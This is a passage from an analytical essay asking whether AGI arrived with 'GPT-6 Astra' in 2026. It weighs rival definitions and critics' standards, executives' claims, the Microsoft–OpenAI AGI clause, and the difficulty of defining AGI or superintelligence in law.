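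Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro wrote another short reply in *Nature*, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2026). They say that claims like this confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. This objection is easier to test than Vannacci's. The Remote Labor Index supports it, because even in November 2026 the best agent fell short of a professional on most projects. But Chen and colleagues could answer that an individual freelancer would do no better on such varied work.

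### Does the standard shift?

Daniel Story, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues use two standards. They describe general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. But when critics object that many of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues say the objection shows an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition refers to humans. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI in their sense, because it would lack human abilities such as motor control.

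The blog post *Turing cycles* identifies a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which people often use to mean superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the essay's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

Chen and colleagues could easily answer Story's objection by leaving motor skills out of the list of tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their AGI score. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without becoming any less intelligent, which is a good reason not to require motor skills. However, the conclusion would then be that AI has reached AGI on a definition that excludes physical work, and many people who read "AGI has arrived" won't add that qualification themselves.

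It is harder to decide whether general intelligence requires goals. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, suggests that a system must form new goals in new situations and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed only to answer questions accurately to count as intelligent. Conner finds this argument too hasty. The comparison will convince people who already think of intelligence as competence, but Deutsch, for example, requires an AGI to choose its own problems, so he would reject the oracle too.

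Models need far more data than children do, and critics take this as a sign that models learn in an inferior way. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. This reply also depends on how intelligence is defined. The two masters play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

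The essay makes a good case that the leading models of early 2026 were more like people than calculators in breadth of ability, but it doesn't show that they met the definitions of AGI that require efficient learning, independent goals or physical skill.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he ended the briefing with the quoted words. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

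Brockman's other remarks show how little he meant to commit to. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this hadn't happened. He now thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

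That is a prediction about opinion, and an opinion poll could test it. Turing thought it absurd to use such a poll to settle whether machines can think. A system could cross most people's thresholds and still fail every strict definition, or cross few of them because most people had never used it.

The interviewer proposed a more specific requirement, that an AGI should keep learning after its training. Brockman replied that a system needed to be able to learn from its user and adapt to what they needed. He considered it a detail whether the system did this by changing its weights or by writing notes in a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the scratchpad as a contortion. Brockman was definite on this question at least, and his position favoured the systems that OpenAI already sells.

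Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on 6 September. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra with achieving AGI and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the processors that AI runs on. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang had already announced the arrival of AGI in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that his second announcement had different grounds. If AGI arrived with Astra in September, he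 must have announced something else in March.

The AGI Society, which runs conferences and a journal on the subject, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

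The comparison also shows how easily the achievements of several systems can be mistaken for those of one. OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two statements. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, which Astra then wrote in a formal language and verified. A company's models may together do a great many things and still resemble MIRI's "Kludge AI" more than a single general system.

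Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported on the claim, but OpenAI's own definitions were not much help in judging it. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared it with the Charter's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. Yet TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the company had left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch. OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans", is even harder to check. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans this meant, at what tasks, and with which tools and memory.

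### What the critics required

The people who rejected or doubted the claim had standards of their own, and these differed as much as those of the people who made it:

| Speaker | View | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AGI has probably arrived | "Most people's" threshold |
| Huang, in March | It has arrived | An agent that builds a briefly successful billion-dollar app |
| Huang, in September | It has arrived | None given |
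| Agüera y Arcas | It arrived with the first large language models | An open-ended range of tasks |
| Toby Walsh | Sceptical | All human cognitive abilities |
| Rebecca Johnson | No one has shown that it has arrived | No stable definition exists |
| Ben Goertzel | Something is missing | A creative spark |
| Joscha Bach | It hasn't arrived | Learning and reasoning much better than people, from far less reading |
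| Gary Marcus | Huang gave no evidence | The ten tasks in his bet with Brundage |

Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect such failures even from a very capable machine. The failures would refute a claim that Astra matched every human ability, but Brockman hadn't claimed that.

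Rebecca Johnson's argument was more cautious. She said she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. This is a reason to suspend judgement about Astra, but it can't show that Astra isn't an AGI, since that would also require a stable definition.

Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That alone is a weak reason to deny that it was AGI, because a human-level machine doesn't have to outperform him. His complaint about creativity is more substantial, though one person's experience with a model in its first two weeks is limited evidence. Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. He expected it to be more compact than a person and to learn much better after reading far less, a standard that no human would meet.

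Financial markets offered another kind of evidence. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' argument that an approaching explosion in growth should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and companies want to borrow more to invest. According to her headline, the market didn't react to Huang's announcement. Interest rates and market reactions are useful evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI, but a machine could have general intelligence without causing explosive growth, for example if it were slow or expensive.

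### Moving the goalposts in both directions

Moving the goalposts means changing a standard after seeing the results. Musser describes two opposite versions of this in AI. People redrew the boundary between human and machine intelligence to keep the two apart after machines mastered chess, after they mastered Go, and again after chatbots became popular. Now the leading companies are trying to remove the boundary.

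Marcus answered Huang within hours, saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of switching to a harder standard. It says that he helped develop the AGI score, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and then turned to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence.

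The dates don't support the simplest form of the accusation, that Marcus invented a harder test after seeing Astra's results. He and Brundage published their tasks in December 2024, ten months before the AGI score and almost two years before Astra. Marcus did, however, pick the harder of two tests that he had already endorsed. Another problem with the bet is that failure wouldn't be strong evidence against generality, since most people would fail too, even though the AGI Society describes success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for it.

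The opposite charge also has some force. Brockman's "most people's threshold" is looser than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which the company has never withdrawn. An agent that produces one successful app could be far too narrow to meet any definition based on breadth. According to Information Age, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders didn't consider themselves bound by the company's definition.

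Changing a standard isn't always wrong. Dropping grandmaster chess as a test of general intelligence, for example, was a correction. One way to tell a correction from an evasion is to apply the new standard to people and to plainly narrow machines. A standard that excludes most people, as Bach's does, is probably too strict, and one that a program with a single talent could pass, like Huang's in March, is too loose. The standard of Chen and colleagues does well on both tests.

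*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why some people might prefer to have no fixed standard. It describes "deep hype" as a promise so grand and distant that nobody can check it now. A vaguely defined technology can attract investors who expect quite different things from it, and its promoters can revise the promise after a disappointment. It's harder to recover from a failure with a narrowly defined technology such as insulin.

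A claim that AGI has already arrived should be easier to test, because people can examine the system. Brockman made his claim somewhat harder to test by talking about how people would see Astra in a few years' time, and Siegler noticed that Altman had done the same. Vagueness also helps critics, who can keep denying that AGI has arrived if they have never specified what would count as AGI.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

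For several years, it could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI later said on its website that its licences and commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology, and that its own board would determine when it had reached AGI. The definition came from OpenAI's Charter, so the outcome depended on the phrase "most economically valuable work".

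Under this arrangement, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain if AGI were never declared. The Charter defines AGI so vaguely that each company could have defended its preferred reading in good faith.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is much easier to measure than generality, but a system can have one without the other. A superb program for designing medicines might earn $100 billion while being useless at everything else, and a system that could do every office job might earn very little if five competitors offered the same thing. Chen and colleagues also say, in Johnson's account, that profitability isn't a defining quality of general intelligence.

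Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. Under the terms in their joint announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less now depended on that decision, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models from after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

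The panel solved one problem, since OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim. However, the announcement gave the panel no definition to apply. If Juniper had been OpenAI's system, one honest panel might have focused on its professional exams and another on how slowly it learned games. The result would have depended heavily on who chose the experts.

The companies then removed AGI from the arrangement. Under revised terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. A fixed date is a poor guide to the state of AI, but neither company can dispute it. By September, Brockman could tell reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The statement "Welcome to the AGI era" therefore had no contractual consequences for OpenAI, whereas two years earlier Microsoft's lawyers would have had to take it seriously.

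### Writing the concept into law

The September announcements had no automatic legal effect either. Constantin reports that the American review Brockman had cited was voluntary and wasn't permission to release the model, and that Europe had no check before release. A law that attached consequences to AGI or superintelligence would need a definition that companies, regulators and courts could all apply.

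The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to define such AI in law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for it. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

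That objection describes a real drawback, but there is a reason for listing precursors. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors fear, a ban that applied only once somebody had built it would come too late. Sanders has called AI a national emergency, and people who share that view will accept a law that catches some harmless systems. But the bill's wording would be a poor test of whether AGI has arrived, because it deliberately includes systems that fall short of AGI.

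In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). This ban would target an activity instead of a level of intelligence, but the boundary of that activity is also unclear. Fried reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models had significantly helped to supervise. A court would have to decide whether such help counts as recursive self-improvement, or whether AI must design the whole successor.

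Even a numerical threshold could leave a loophole. Suppose a law banned any system with an AGI score above 90%. A company could build a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage, which would score exactly 90% and remain legal. Customers could then add the missing memory with separate software. If the law used the geometric mean, the same system would score zero. Lawmakers would have to choose how to combine the ability scores, knowing that companies would design their systems around that choice.

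Laws in force mostly avoid the problem by regulating something easier to measure. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does define a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", though it does not require the model to match a human. But the Act's stricter rules apply to models with high-impact capabilities, and it presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

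The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do. Better methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and a very large model could still be narrow. But a developer can calculate the amount before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

American defence law now uses the term AGI. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could enable AGI. The committee can do this without agreeing on where AGI begins, but if a law made building AGI a crime, companies would need to know in advance what counted as AGI.
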